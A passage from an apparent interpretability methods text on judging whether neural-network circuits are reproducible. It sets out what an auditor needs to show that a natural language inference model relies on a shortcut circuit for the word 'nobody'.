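A reproducible result doesn't necessarily show what a network computes. For example, a probe can find sentiment in one random network after another.

Circuits aren't in the table, but they do well on the first condition because an ablation can refute a claim that a behaviour needs a circuit. On the second, Makou and colleagues' results suggest that a circuit's function is more reproducible than its exact connections. The third is the least tested, because most of these experiments measure circuits on new examples of a familiar kind. Makou and colleagues' transfer test goes a little further, but changing word frequency is mild compared with removing a shortcut.

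Meeting these conditions takes a lot of work, and a simpler behavioural test will often answer the auditor's question. Producing the 75 circuits, including the searches, took about 736 GPU hours for one copying task on models that are small by current standards.

### What a shortcut claim needs

Suppose an auditor claims that a natural language inference model uses a particular circuit to turn the word "nobody" into the label "contradiction". The auditor must first show that rewording sentences to avoid "nobody" changes the model's answers. If it doesn't, there is no shortcut to explain.

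The auditor should then search for the circuit using pairs of sentences that differ in the cue but have the same correct label, and repeat the search with other sentences and a second method. The circuits needn't have exactly the same connections, but each should work on the sentences used to find the others.

The studies above compare different tasks, but the auditor needs to separate the shortcut from the relevant evidence within one task. Suppose removing the circuit cuts the errors caused by "nobody" from 30% to 6%, while accuracy on contradictions without negation words falls only from 85% to 84%. If removing similar random components has neither effect, the circuit mainly carries the cue. If removing the circuit instead lowers accuracy on those contradictions to 60%, the circuit helps to detect contradictions in general, and calling it a shortcut circuit would be wrong. The text-to-SQL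 test did not separate the shortcut from the evidence in this way.

The auditor should run the same procedure on a model trained on data in which "nobody" is equally common under every label. If the procedure finds an equally convincing shortcut circuit there, it is flawed. The auditor should also use the claim to predict unmeasured results, such as which entailed sentences with "nobody" the model will get wrong and which of those errors will disappear when the circuit is removed.

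Failing to find a circuit is much weaker evidence than finding one, because a search that tests components one at a time can miss a cue that affects the answer through two routes.
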